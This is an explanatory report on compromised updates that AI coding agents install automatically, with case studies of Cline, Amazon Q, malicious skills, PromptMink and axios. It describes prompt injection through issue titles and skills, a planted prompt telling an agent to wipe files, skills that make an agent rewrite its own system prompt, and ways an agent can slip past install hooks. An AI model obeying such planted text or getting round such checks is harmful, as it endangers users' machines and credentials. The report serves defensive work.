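# Compromised updates that AI agents deploy automatically, and how to gate them

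## What is an update pipeline, and which of its decisions do AI agents take over?

An update pipeline is the series of steps that takes a new version of software from its publication to the systems that run it. Organizations automate much of this pipeline because old versions accumulate known security holes and a typical application depends on more components than its developers could update by hand. AI agents now install packages, merge changes and push them to live systems, often without anyone looking at the change. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it edit files, run commands and call other services.

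This automation delivers a bad version as readily as a good one. A compromised update is a new version of software, configuration, instructions or a model that someone has tampered with and that reaches users through a channel they trust. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) mentions malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, that were released in March 2026 through a hijacked publishing account and brought in a program that gave remote control of the machine. The defenses against such releases are gates, which are conditions an update must meet before it moves to the next step. Where a gate can go depends on where in the pipeline decisions are made. The condition may be a minimum age, a valid signature, a reviewer's approval or a clean run on a few machines first.

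### One update, from publication to production

Suppose a small online shop uses a package, a bundle of reusable code, to connect to its payment provider. The package is a dependency of the shop's application. The package's own dependencies are transitive dependencies of the application, which the shop's developers never chose and may not know by name.

The package's maintainer finishes version 2.4.2 and uploads it to a registry, a public store such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). Anyone who holds the maintainer's publishing credentials can also upload a version.

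Next, the shop has to select the version. The file that lists its project's dependencies may pin the package, which means fixing it to exactly 2.4.1, but more often it gives a range. In npm's notation, `^2.4.1` accepts every release from 2.4.1 up to, but not including, 3.0.0. The range relies on semantic versioning, a convention in which a change to the first number signals incompatibility, a change to the second marks new features, and a change to the third marks bug fixes. Tanaka and colleagues report that Decan and Mens found in 2021 that most dependency declarations use such ranges and so accept new releases automatically. The convention covers only compatibility, and an attacker with the maintainer's account can give a malicious release a number within the accepted range.

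A lockfile narrows the range further. In it, the package manager records the exact version of every package it installed, including transitive ones, usually with a hash (a fingerprint of the contents). As long as the project installs from its lockfile, it won't install version 2.4.2. If someone deletes or regenerates the file, the package manager chooses versions again and normally takes the newest release that fits the range.

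The next step is installation, which can run code as well as copy files. A package can include an install script that runs as soon as the package arrives, with the permissions of whoever started the installation, unless the settings block such scripts. Code from the new release can therefore run before the shop's application has ever called it.

A developer proposes the change as a pull request, which colleagues can inspect before it joins the main copy of the code. The build system (often called CI/CD) is an automated service that tests, builds, publishes and deploys code. It fetches the proposal, installs the new version and runs the tests. A reviewer then approves and merges the change, and the build system copies the result to the production servers. Because the build system has usually installed the new version before the reviewer approves it, review at the merge protects production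 but not the build machine, which may hold the keys for publishing and deploying.

| Step | What a person used to decide | What can settle it now |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Is this release ready? | A build system that publishes automatically, or an agent with a publishing token |
| Select | Do we want this version? | A version range, an update bot or an agent |
| Install | Should this run here, now? | The build system, or an agent in the middle of a task |
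| Test | Do the results look right? | A pass-or-fail rule, or an agent that repairs failures |
| Merge | Does the change make sense? | An auto-merge rule or an agent |
| Deploy | When, and to which machines? | The build system or an orchestrator |

### From update bots to orchestrators

Update bots such as Renovate and GitHub's Dependabot took over the job of checking for new releases. They are conventional automation that follows configured rules on a schedule. The bot compares a project's declared versions with the registry and opens a pull request when it finds a newer one. A person still reads and merges that request, unless the project has set up auto-merge, which merges it once the tests pass.

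In 2023, auto-merge was the exception. Third-party auto-merge tools merged 8.17% of Dependabot's pull requests, although 56.2% of the update-check frequencies in Dependabot configurations were daily (He et al., quoted in Tanaka et al.). These figures are dated and cover only Dependabot, so they leave out coding agents that merge their own work. In spring 2026, Tanaka et al. found a Dependabot configuration file in 1,529 of 9,165 of GitHub's most-starred repositories, about 17%. The file shows that a project has configured Dependabot, but not who or what approves the merge.

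Coding agents can take over several steps at once. An agent asked to fix a broken build may delete the lockfile, reinstall all dependencies, rerun the tests and commit the result if they pass. The blog post *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) describes how an agent that regenerates a lockfile in a temporary sandbox can pull in a backdoored minor release that the old lockfile would have kept out. An agent can read the output of the commands it runs, so the post goes too far in saying that a developer might notice a suspicious install script there but an agent won't. Still, nothing requires the agent to report the script, and its task was to get the build working.

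An agent's version changes can also be harder to review. A bot's pull request typically contains little besides the version change, while an agent may change the version alongside edits to many other files, or in a sandbox without opening a pull request.

An orchestrator is a program or agent that assigns work to other agents and pushes software or settings to them. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes the agent version as a central agent that manages how tasks are distributed and executed. When an orchestrator also chooses versions, its choice applies to every agent beneath it, and it takes over the deployment decision as well.

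How often agents act without approval is harder to establish. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs publicly disclosed failures and labels each by how independently the system acted. Of the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 228 are labeled "semi-autonomous" or "fully autonomous", and only 25 are labeled "approval-gated copilot", where a consequential action required explicit confirmation. These records show that agents act without a confirmation step at each action. However, the registry covers only disclosed failures and doesn't count deployed agents, so it can't be used to calculate the share of code that agents write or merge unreviewed.

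### What an agent adds to a bot

A conventional update bot raises the versions of packages the project already uses, but an agent can also add new packages. It may pick one that no developer on the team has heard of, and sometimes the model invents a plausible name for a package that does not exist, which an attacker can then register. Pinning does not protect the first installation of a package, because there is no earlier version to keep.

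Unlike a bot, an agent also reads package descriptions, documentation and bug reports to decide what to do next, so text in any of them can steer it. Planting text that an agent then treats as an instruction is called prompt injection. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) makes the broader point that an agent's behavior depends on information and capabilities it picks up while running, as well as on the model and the developer's prompt. The paper calls this "stochastic dependency resolution". A lockfile can fix the packages an application starts with, but it can't fix what the agent will read later, such as a web page.

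An agent that edits code, opens pull requests and deploys needs credentials for all three, and any malicious install script it triggers runs with the agent's access. A DEF CON 34 poster on the AI Village site reports finding build-system agents that held highly privileged access tokens and also acted on text they read. An attacker could inject a prompt into one agent so that it posted a comment mentioning a second agent, which triggered the second agent's own actions. This was a demonstrated path toward a supply-chain compromise, and the poster does not report that criminals had used it.

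Finally, an agent with write access to its working directory may be able to change its own configuration: its standing instructions, its list of permitted commands, and the tools it connects to. Configuration can also come from outside. According to *package security problems for ai agents*, the agent platform OpenClaw automatically loaded plugins from a folder in the user's current project without checking whether the user trusted them. If a user cloned a repository with a malicious plugin in that folder, the attacker's code ran when the agent started.

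### Hooks

Instructing an agent to avoid new releases is a weak control, because the model may misinterpret the instruction or a prompt injection may override it. A hook is a fixed check that runs outside the model before the agent acts, and it can block the action whatever the model outputs.

The model proposes an action, such as the command `npm install some-package`. Before executing the command, the program that runs the agent passes it to a hook, usually a short script, which checks it against a rule. The rule might require every installation to name an exact version that is at least seven days old. If the command breaks the rule, the program blocks it and returns the reason to the model, which can then try something else.

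A hook only checks what passes through it. If it searches for the words `npm install`, an agent can bypass it without bad intent by writing a build script that contains those words and running the script under another name. The hook must also be stored where the agent cannot edit it. Installing a hook can itself be a risk. In OpenClaw, which distributes hooks as installable archives, a malicious archive could write files outside its intended folder during installation.

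### What can arrive as an update

In a system that includes agents, packages are only one of the things that change:

- **Packages**, from registries such as npm and PyPI.
- **Build actions**, reusable steps that a build system downloads and runs, often by a label that the action's owner can move to new code.
- **Skills**, reusable packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do.
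- **Tool servers**, programs that offer tools to an agent, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If somebody else hosts the server, its behavior can change without the user installing anything.
- **System prompts and rules files**, the standing instructions an agent receives before its task.
- **Settings**, such as permissions, network addresses and feature switches.
- **Models**, either as downloaded files or as a hosted service whose provider can put a new version behind the old name.

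An ordinary package lockfile covers the first item and little of the rest. An update can also be dangerous without containing code. SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents* reports that researchers at Pillar Security used invisible characters to hide instructions in rules files. In demonstrations, coding assistants followed those instructions and added an external script to the files they generated without telling the user.

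A compromised update is deliberately harmful, unlike a faulty one, in which an honest publisher has made a mistake. Faults tend to show up as failed tests or server crashes, as happens with faulty configuration pushes, but an attacker can build a compromised update that passes the tests and keeps the application working while it copies credentials. Some cases are harder to classify. In 2022 the legitimate maintainer of the package colors.js published a sabotaged release, and projects with loose version ranges picked it up automatically. A check on the publisher's identity would have passed, but the release still belongs with compromised updates because it deliberately damaged downstream projects through a trusted channel.

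### How OWASP classifies the problem

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its ranked lists of software risks, published a list for AI agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, on December 9, 2025. It worked with more than 100 experts and practitioners on the list (OWASP, 2025). Two entries, ASI04 ("Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities") and ASI08 ("Cascading Failures"), relate to updates.

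The automatic deployment cascade falls under ASI08. As *package security problems for ai agents* retells it, an orchestrator pulls in a poisoned or faulty package release, which then spreads automatically to all connected agents. Agents that depend on the orchestrator's output are also affected. With ordinary packages, according to the post, a developer might see a broken build and pin the old version, while an agent with pre-approved installations keeps running. The post presents this as a scenario and cites no incident. Its precedents, colors.js and the 2016 removal of left-pad from npm, which broke thousands of builds within hours, both involved conventional automation.

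The scenario covers a "poisoned or faulty" release because ASI08 concerns "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". The security vendor Adversa AI quotes this OWASP wording in *Cascading failures in agentic AI*. ASI04 concerns the component itself. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, summarizes it as poisoned or impersonated tools, prompts, models and connections that bring malicious logic into an agent at runtime.

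To label their catalog, Kumar and colleagues turned the two entries into working rules. They assign ASI04 when a skill, package, model, registry or update is hostile, compromised or tampered with, and ASI08 when a fault spreads beyond its origin across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet. By these rules, a tampered package that steals one agent's keys is ASI04 alone. An honest mistake in a settings file that an orchestrator sends to two hundred agents is ASI08 alone, and a tampered release sent the same way is both. Of the 451 records within the list's scope, 350 carry more than one of the ten category codes.

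The two entries need different gates. For components, Sotiropoulos recommends pinned versions, signed manifests (signed lists of what a component contains) and sandboxes for third-party tools. He recommends rate limits and separating agents into segments to limit spread. A broken release from an honest publisher will still pass a signature check. Rate limits can slow the spread of a poisoned release, but they don't protect the first machine that installs it.

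## How does a compromised update enter the pipeline?

A pipeline accepts a compromised update because the update arrives through a trusted channel, usually the normal registry and under the normal name. An attacker can get into that channel by stealing a maintainer's publishing credential or by exploiting a build system that processes untrusted input while holding secrets. Some attackers publish a harmless skill or package, then make it malicious once people rely on it. If an agent chooses the packages, an attacker can also try to influence its choice. Incidents often combine these routes.

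### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers use as an editor extension or from the command line. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen npm token, a publishing credential, to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line package. The token gave its holder the same power as the hijacked axios account.

The compromised Cline release differed from the previous one in a single file, which had a new version number and an added install script. The script put OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's machine. The program was byte-for-byte identical, so Cline kept working as before.

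According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the weakness dated from December 21, 2025, when the company automated its first response to GitHub issues (bug reports and requests that anyone can file). Each new issue, whoever filed it, started a build job in which Anthropic's model Claude read the issue and replied. Claude had a shell, so it could run any command on the build machine. The job inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, so anyone could put instructions to Claude in a title, an attack called prompt injection.

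In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) tested this on a copy of the repository, using a planted instruction to install a package. The model complied in every attempt, and the package's install script ran before the model could inspect the code.

The issue job could read the source code but not change it, and it had no publishing token. But it shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. GitHub's build system keeps downloaded dependencies in this cache to save time, and any job on the main branch can write to it, even one that was never set up to use it. An attacker who controlled the issue job could replace the legitimate entries with tampered ones. The nightly job, which had the tokens for npm and two extension stores, would then load and run the tampered files.

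Those tokens could also publish production releases. The extension stores tie a token to a publisher, and npm ties this kind of token to a package. Cline used the same publisher and package for both kinds of release.

### The unanswered report and the surviving token

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He followed up on January 8, messaged the chief executive on January 18 and wrote again on February 7, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes.

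Someone else had already found the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used public GitHub archives to show that an unknown account had opened an issue with planted instructions in Cline's real repository on January 28, twelve days before Khan's post. The text copied Khan's tests, which he had run in a publicly visible repository. Khan also noticed failures in the nightly jobs between January 31 and February 3 that were consistent with a tampered cache. Bargury is highly confident that the same account later published version 2.3.0, but the evidence for this is circumstantial, and Khan writes only that it was "presumably" the same actor.

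Removing the jobs did not invalidate credentials that had already been stolen. When Cline replaced its credentials on February 9, it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The team checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens. A day later, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working Cline credentials, and he forwarded it to Cline. Cline replied on February 11 that it had revoked everything. On February 17, someone used the token that was still active to publish the compromised release.

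StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, flagged the compromised Cline release after 14 minutes. According to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), a user account had uploaded it by hand, whereas earlier releases came from the build system, and it lacked provenance, the signed record of how a release was built. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the compromised one seven minutes later, about eight hours after it appeared. By then it had about 4,000 downloads. The security company Socket, in a report reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, estimated that the package usually got around 90,000 downloads a week, which comes to about 4,300 in eight hours. The attacker therefore seems not to have needed to promote the release, because the package's ordinary traffic was enough.

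Sources disagree about how serious this was. OSV's official advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), gives it a low severity rating because OpenClaw is legitimate software. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs agreed, telling The Hacker News (2026) that the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service. Likhith considers OpenClaw a dangerous payload because it can run commands and read the whole disk, and he contradicts Plate by saying that the service installs itself. The low rating fits the reported harm but understates the danger, because an attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that steals passwords. The install script also requested the newest version of OpenClaw at that moment, so each affected machine received a second unreviewed update.

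Each link in the chain had an available safeguard. Khan recommended the first three in the table, and the next three match changes that Cline made or began afterward. The last is a precaution users could have taken themselves.

| Link in the chain | Safeguard that would have broken it |
|---|---|
| A stranger's text reached an agent with a shell | Give the agent only the reading and commenting tools that the job needs |
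| The issue job and the release job shared a cache | Use no cache in any job that holds publishing credentials |
| A test-release token could publish production releases | Publish test releases under a separate package and publisher account |
| Nobody acted on the January 1 report | Monitor the security inbox and set response deadlines |
| The exposed token survived the replacement | Confirm that the old token itself no longer works |
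| npm accepted a manual upload with a long-lived token | Allow publishing only from the build system, with short-lived credentials |
| Users' machines ran the new install script | Block install scripts, or pin an exact version |

Removing the cache from the release job would probably have been the best single measure. It would have worked no matter how the attacker took over the issue job, and it doesn't depend on a model resisting planted instructions.

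The sixth safeguard, publishing through short-lived credentials, works only if the project also revokes its old tokens. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* shows that Cline's build system already used such credentials to publish a nightly release. However, the old token was still valid, and the attacker used it.

### Amazon Q: an update that carried an instruction

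The attacker got into Cline through an agent. In the Amazon Q incident of July 2025, an attacker got in through a conventional build system and intended the agent to do the damage on users' machines.

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that runs as an extension to the editor Visual Studio Code. Its project used CodeBuild, a build service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that could build pull requests automatically. According to an AWS bulletin (2025), a malicious pull request could extract the repository's access token from the build machine's memory. An attacker used this method against the extension's project. In its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS admits that the token was "inappropriately scoped". The attacker used it to commit code, which the release process then included automatically.

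Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses commit records to set out the sequence of events. On July 13 the attacker put the harmful text in a file outside the main branch. The only change to the main branch was a small addition to the packaging script, which fetched that file during production builds but not test builds. Tests therefore never ran on what users would receive. The compromised version, 1.84.0, went out on July 17. Developers removed the addition late the next day, and version 1.85.0 followed about 31 hours after 1.84.0.

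The harmful text was a prompt instructing an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, as 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported. The code around it only had to start Amazon's agent on the user's machine, with confirmations turned off, and pass it the prompt.

This update is hard to catch with a scanner that looks for malicious code, because the destructive part is a paragraph of English and the program meant to carry it out is a legitimate one that the user already has. Requiring the agent to ask before each action would not have helped either, because the code that started the agent could turn that requirement off. Limits outside the agent's control are more dependable. For example, if the developer's cloud credentials can't delete production systems, an agent that uses them can't either.

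AWS says a syntax error kept the code from executing. The attacker told 404 Media, in an interview quoted by SC Media, that the defect was deliberate, a warning to see whether Amazon would "publicly own up". The Stack disputes part of AWS's account, reporting that the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customers' machines. It also quotes AWS specialist Corey Quinn, who argues that AWS could not know that nothing had happened, because the prompt's instructions were to log deletions only on the user's own computer. None of these accounts names a customer who lost data.

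The original pull request, which the attacker claimed to have submitted in June, is also missing from the public record. Zenity Labs searched GitHub's archives and found nothing from the attacker's account. The Stack describes how an attacker can add malicious code to a pull request, wait for the automatic build and then erase the code before a person looks. A reviewer at the merge step would see a harmless change or no change.

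AWS advises projects not to build pull requests from untrusted contributors automatically, and to remove write permission from build credentials wherever possible. A filter that admits only trusted contributors can still let outsiders through if it is poorly written. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) describes four of the company's own repositories where the filter for trusted account numbers was so loose that an outsider could obtain a number that passed. Researchers at the security company Wiz had used the flaw to take over a repository. According to Wiz's *CodeBreach*, AWS has since added an option to hold a build until someone approves it in a comment.

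### Skills that turn malicious after they are listed

Users already trusted Cline and Amazon, so neither attacker had to earn that trust. An attacker without a stolen token can build trust by publishing a clean copy of popular software.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents a case from July 2026. On July 2, an attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organization with a nearly identical name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh, a public directory run by Vercel, on July 5. They were still unchanged, and one already showed 2,264 installs.

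On July 11 the attacker added harmful steps to a setup document and placed it in seven locations. An agent that followed the document would download and run a program that searched the machine for passwords, keys and cloud credentials. That day the six skills together showed 46,600 installs, and the directory listed them among its trending skills. Vercel and GitHub took them down three weeks later, on August 2, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

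The directory's counters had reached more than 1.7 million installs by then. This total is not a count of victims, because it includes repeat installs, adds up several skills that refer to one another, and includes some installs from before July 11. Zenity Labs does not know how many people the attack affected.

The same attacker also uploaded two packages to PyPI with similar credential-stealing code. Defenders caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills probably lasted longer partly because the harmful text was in a separate setup document, so a reviewer who read only the main skill file would have missed it. Each main file described a legitimate task and sent the agent to the setup document only when Paperclip needed installing. The setup document presented the attacker's version as the only supported one and warned against the genuine package.

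Pinning the skills to their July 5 contents would have kept users on clean copies, but pinning them on July 12 would have kept the malicious ones in place. Even a well-timed pin covers only the files it records, and the Paperclip skills fetched their program from the attacker's server, where it could change at any time.

Inga Cherny of Cato Networks had demonstrated that weakness the year before. As Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025) reports, she took a skill that Anthropic had published and added a function that downloads outside code. Claude reviewed the skill's visible code before running it but couldn't see the code it would download, which was ransomware. Marketplace scans also miss code that arrives later. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* points out that a scan happens once, while the owner of a linked page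 can rewrite it at any time.

A gate for skills should therefore record a hash of every file, including secondary documents, and treat any change as a new skill that needs approval. It should also stop the agent from running code that a skill downloads.

Deleting a malicious skill may not be enough to undo its effects. Zenity (2026) found one that instructed the agent to edit its own system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if it was deleted. Another replaced Claude's own tool for creating skills. Zenity published these findings to launch a scanning service, so it has an interest in concluding that reading a skill's text is inadequate, but the Paperclip case supports that conclusion. After removing a malicious skill, a user should also compare the agent's standing instructions with a known good copy.

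### PromptMink: bait packages for coding agents

*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), written for the security company ReversingLabs, describes the PromptMink campaign. The attackers put malicious code in the dependencies of the packages they advertised, not in the packages themselves. These bait packages had working functions for cryptocurrency projects. Each listed many dependencies, most of them popular and genuine, but a few stole secrets. One bait package for the Solana blockchain had no malicious dependency until version 1.0.2.

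This arrangement let the attackers recover quickly from takedowns. When npm removed the malicious dependency on October 7, 2025, the attackers uploaded the same code under a new name that day and then changed the bait to depend on it. The bait kept its name and whatever reputation it had earned. Pezo counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months. He attributes them to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, because the infrastructure and targets match the group's usual ones.

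On February 28, 2026, a commit that listed Claude Opus as co-author added the Solana bait to an autonomous crypto-trading agent, along with the malicious dependency, which put users' wallets at risk. Pezo suspects that coding agents were always the intended audience, because the packages' documentation makes elaborate promises about how well they work. He also notes that agents are easier to target than people in one respect, since attackers can test their wording on a model before they publish it.

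There is little evidence that agents are easier targets than people. Pezo found two cases in which the packages were used. One was a commit that listed a model as co-author, which shows that the model contributed to the commit, but a person may have chosen the package. The other was a bot that wrote on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that the bait package had a function it needed. Pezo says the packages fooled agents more successfully than people, but he gives no count of human victims.

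The bait package contained no malicious code, so a check of that package alone would have passed it. No matter who made the choice, the gate has to identify every transitive dependency and check them all before anything is installed.

### Steering an agent's choice through a skill

PromptMink's bait had to appeal to an agent that was looking for a package, whereas a malicious skill can recommend one directly. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) calls this second method "dependency steering" and measures how well it works. The attacker in the study can edit a skill's text but cannot tamper with the model, the user's request or the registry.

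The researchers gave five open-weight models ordinary Python tasks with an altered skill loaded. Some tasks came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the others. They then counted how often an invented package they had chosen appeared in the output's imports, installation commands or dependency lists. They used 90% of the tasks to develop the skills and held back 10% for testing.

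In the simplest version, the skill only recommended the package. In the optimized version, one language model wrote a passage in the style of a company security policy, another scored the results, and the process reused whatever had worked. The first two columns of results below cover model-written tasks about packages that have long been popular, and the last covers Stack Overflow's top questions of all time.

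| Model | Simple recommendation | Optimized skill | Optimized skill, Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 79% | 39% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 35% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 67% | 90% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 61% | 94% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 88% | 100% | 62% |

With a harmless skill, the largest model made up package names in at most 3.7% of cases on any of the four task sets. It was still the easiest model to steer, so a model that rarely invents packages can still reliably follow a bad recommendation.

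These rates come from a setting where the skill could name the package openly and was scored only on success, not on whether a reader would find the passage suspicious. In a separate test, the researchers hid the name to different degrees. Splitting it into pieces made little difference, but when they removed it or obscured it heavily, the success rate fell to zero. The skill has to contain the name in a form the model can reconstruct. A text search of the skill may miss a name that is split into pieces, but the complete name has to appear when the agent tries to install the package.

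Existing scanners did poorly at detecting the altered skills. Of three tools that analyze a skill's text with fixed rules, two found nothing and one reported a low risk. One of four tools based on language models or agents caught the altered skills, as did a sandbox that ran them and monitored their behavior. Liu and colleagues then fed the findings of those two successful tools back into the optimization for one model. Afterward, the language-model tool no longer flagged the skills, and the sandbox lowered its verdict from "malicious" to "suspicious". The steering rate fell from 90% to 66%, which would still be high enough to be useful to an attacker.

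The study tested small open models and no commercial coding agents, and it measured what the models wrote, not whether a package was then installed. The test sets also appear to be small, since the 90% figure was reported as 89.66%, which is what 26 successes in 29 tasks would give. The exact rates may not carry over to current products, which can look up a package before using it. But finding the package would not show that it is safe, because the attacker can register the name in advance.

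A hook that checks each installation against a list of approved packages would block a package that an agent was steered into choosing, once the package's full name appears. The list has to cover transitive dependencies, or a PromptMink-style bait package could pass the check and then bring in the malicious code. It also has to specify versions, because approving packages by name alone would have let Cline 2.3.0 through.

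## How far and how fast does a compromised update spread?

A compromised update can spread in three ways. Many systems can download the same release before the registry removes it. The malware can steal a publishing credential from one victim, and the attacker can use it to release a compromised version of another project. An orchestrator can also take in the update and push it to every agent it manages. Most of the evidence concerns downloads and stolen credentials, and nearly all of it comes from ordinary package managers and build systems. AI agents play only a minor part in it.

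### The axios compromise of March 31, 2026

JavaScript programs use axios to send requests over the web, and the package gets more than 100 million downloads a week. The attacker compromised it through its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) describes how the attacker posed as the founder of a real company and invited Saayman to a fake company Slack workspace, then to a video call. During the call, someone told him that a component on his computer was out of date. The "update" he installed was a remote access trojan (RAT), a program that lets an outsider control the machine. It gave the attacker access to his npm credentials, even though he had two-factor authentication turned on.

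The attacker left the axios code alone and added one dependency, plain-crypto-js, whose name imitates the genuine package crypto-js. The fake package's install script downloaded a remote access trojan for Mac, Windows or Linux, then replaced its own package file with a clean copy so a later inspection would find nothing odd. The attacker had published a harmless version of plain-crypto-js about 18 hours earlier to give the package some history.

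The time of the public warning and the earlier of the two removal times come from eSentire's *Examining the blast radius from the axios npm supply chain compromise*. The other times below come from Huntress, a security company that monitors its customers' computers.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 30, 23:59:12 | The attacker publishes the malicious version of plain-crypto-js |
| March 31, 00:05:41 | Socket's automated scanner flags that package as malware |
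| 00:21:58 | The attacker publishes axios 1.14.1, with the label "latest" |
| 00:23:27 | A Mac that Huntress monitors runs the RAT, 89 seconds later |
| 00:58:05 | Huntress sees the first infected Windows machine |
| 01:00:57 | The attacker publishes axios 0.30.4, for projects on the older branch |
| 01:46 | Joe Desimone of the security company Elastic warns the public |
| 03:25 to 03:30 | npm removes both versions |

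The slow step here was removal. Socket flagged the malicious dependency 16 minutes before axios began to use it, but the removal came more than three hours after that alert. The attacker caused some of the delay by using Saayman's hijacked GitHub account to delete the issues in which outsiders reported the compromise. A second maintainer stepped in, but he had fewer permissions than the hijacked account, so he couldn't lock it out and had to contact npm directly.

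Huntress counted at least 135 computers among its customers that contacted the attacker's server, but this count gives little indication of the worldwide total. SentinelOne's *Securing the Supply Chain* estimates 600,000 downloads of the malicious versions. All versions of axios together usually get about 1.8 million downloads in three hours, so the estimate is plausible if roughly a third of those were of the newest release. Build systems download the same packages repeatedly, so the number of machines that downloaded the malicious versions must be lower.

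Many victims got axios only as a dependency of other software. Huntress found the malicious dependency inside a WordPress development tool and traced another infection to a Datadog package. According to Tafani-Dereeper, 174,000 npm packages depend on axios. Whether an installation picked up the bad release then depended on the version range. `^1.13.6` accepts 1.14.1, while `~1.13.4` accepts only 1.13.4 and later 1.13 releases.

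AI agents appear once in Huntress' account. During the investigation, an analyst wrote that infections were "coming from multiple sources and not just OpenClaw". OpenClaw, an agent platform, was therefore one route, but it is unclear from the remark whether an agent, rather than a person, started any of those installations.

The malware had faults that limited what it did on the machines it reached. Tafani-Dereeper read the code and found that the Linux version crashed in containers and build jobs after sending an initial list of folders. He found that the Windows version was set to download itself again at each login but never started its main function. Huntress contradicts this second finding, describing the Windows version as reporting to its server every minute. Both agree that the Windows version survived a restart, so the attacker could have delivered a repaired version later.

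### OpenAI's signing workflow

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) confirms that one of the company's build jobs downloaded and ran the malicious axios 1.14.1. The job was conventional automation on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build system, and it helped sign OpenAI's Mac applications, including ChatGPT Desktop and the coding agent Codex. Signing attaches a cryptographic mark that a Mac uses to identify who made a program, so the job had access to the certificate used to create that mark.

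OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not get the certificate, based on when the job loaded the certificate and when the malware ran. The company replaced the certificate anyway, and Mac users had until May 8 to update their applications. OpenAI found no evidence of altered software or of access to user data.

OpenAI blamed two settings. The job referred to a build action by a movable label instead of an exact commit, and it had no `minimumReleaseAge`, which makes a package manager ignore releases younger than a chosen age. The age rule would have been the more direct protection because axios 1.14.1 existed for only three hours, whereas an action fixed to one commit can still install packages by version range when it runs.

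If the attacker had obtained the certificate, one careless download could have led to malware signed as OpenAI's. Notarization, a separate check by Apple, limits that danger because macOS by default blocks applications that haven't passed it. OpenAI stopped new notarizations under the old certificate.

OpenAI then sped up its use of age rules and other controls. Even so, its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* shows that a later attack through npm forced the company to revoke a signing certificate again, effective June 12.

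### A simple model of exposure

Suppose that every system checks for new releases once every *T* hours, that the check times are evenly spread, and that a compromised release stays available for *D* hours. At the moment of publication, a system's next check is equally likely to fall at any point in the coming *T* hours. The system takes the bad release if that check comes before the removal. The share of systems exposed is therefore

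**min(1, *D* / *T*)**

With the three-hour axios window, a daily check exposes 3/24 of systems, or 12.5%, and an hourly check exposes all of them. The same calculation for the Cline release and the Paperclip skills gives these results:

| Compromised update | Exposure window | Hourly checks | Daily checks | Weekly checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| axios | 3 hours | 100% | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| Cline | 8 hours | 100% | 33% | 4.8% |
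| Paperclip skills | 22 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These shares count only systems that accept the newest version automatically, which excludes any system that installs from an intact lockfile. If only 40% of systems accept new versions automatically, the results must be multiplied by 0.4 to get the share of all systems.

The 89 seconds is the time to the *first* infection in a large group of machines, though SentinelOne cites it to argue that manual work leaves no time to respond. Among 1,000 machines that each install once a day at random times, the first installation comes after about 86 seconds on average, although the typical machine won't install anything for hours. In the model, exposures build up at a steady rate until the removal or until every system has checked, so each minute saved prevents about as many exposures as any other. Desimone's warning came 84 minutes into a window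 of about 183. If npm had removed axios 1.14.1 at that moment, a little over half of the exposures among daily checkers would not have happened.

Several things that the formula leaves out push the true figure up or down:

- **Transitive dependencies.** The formula covers one release, while an application may depend on hundreds of packages. If five of them had a three-hour compromise in the course of a year, at unrelated times, a system with daily checks would have a 49% chance of taking in at least one (1 − 0.875⁵).
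- **Cached copies.** A company's internal mirror or a container image (a packaged copy of an application and everything it needs) can hold a bad release after the registry has deleted it. For machines that install from the copy, *D* runs until someone deletes the copy as well. A cache can also protect, if it keeps serving an older version during the window.
- **Uneven timing.** Many scheduled jobs run on the hour. A daily job set for midnight UTC would have missed axios 1.14.1 by 22 minutes, while one set for 2 a.m. would have caught it every time.
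- **Harm.** An exposed machine may hold nothing worth stealing, or the malware may crash on it.

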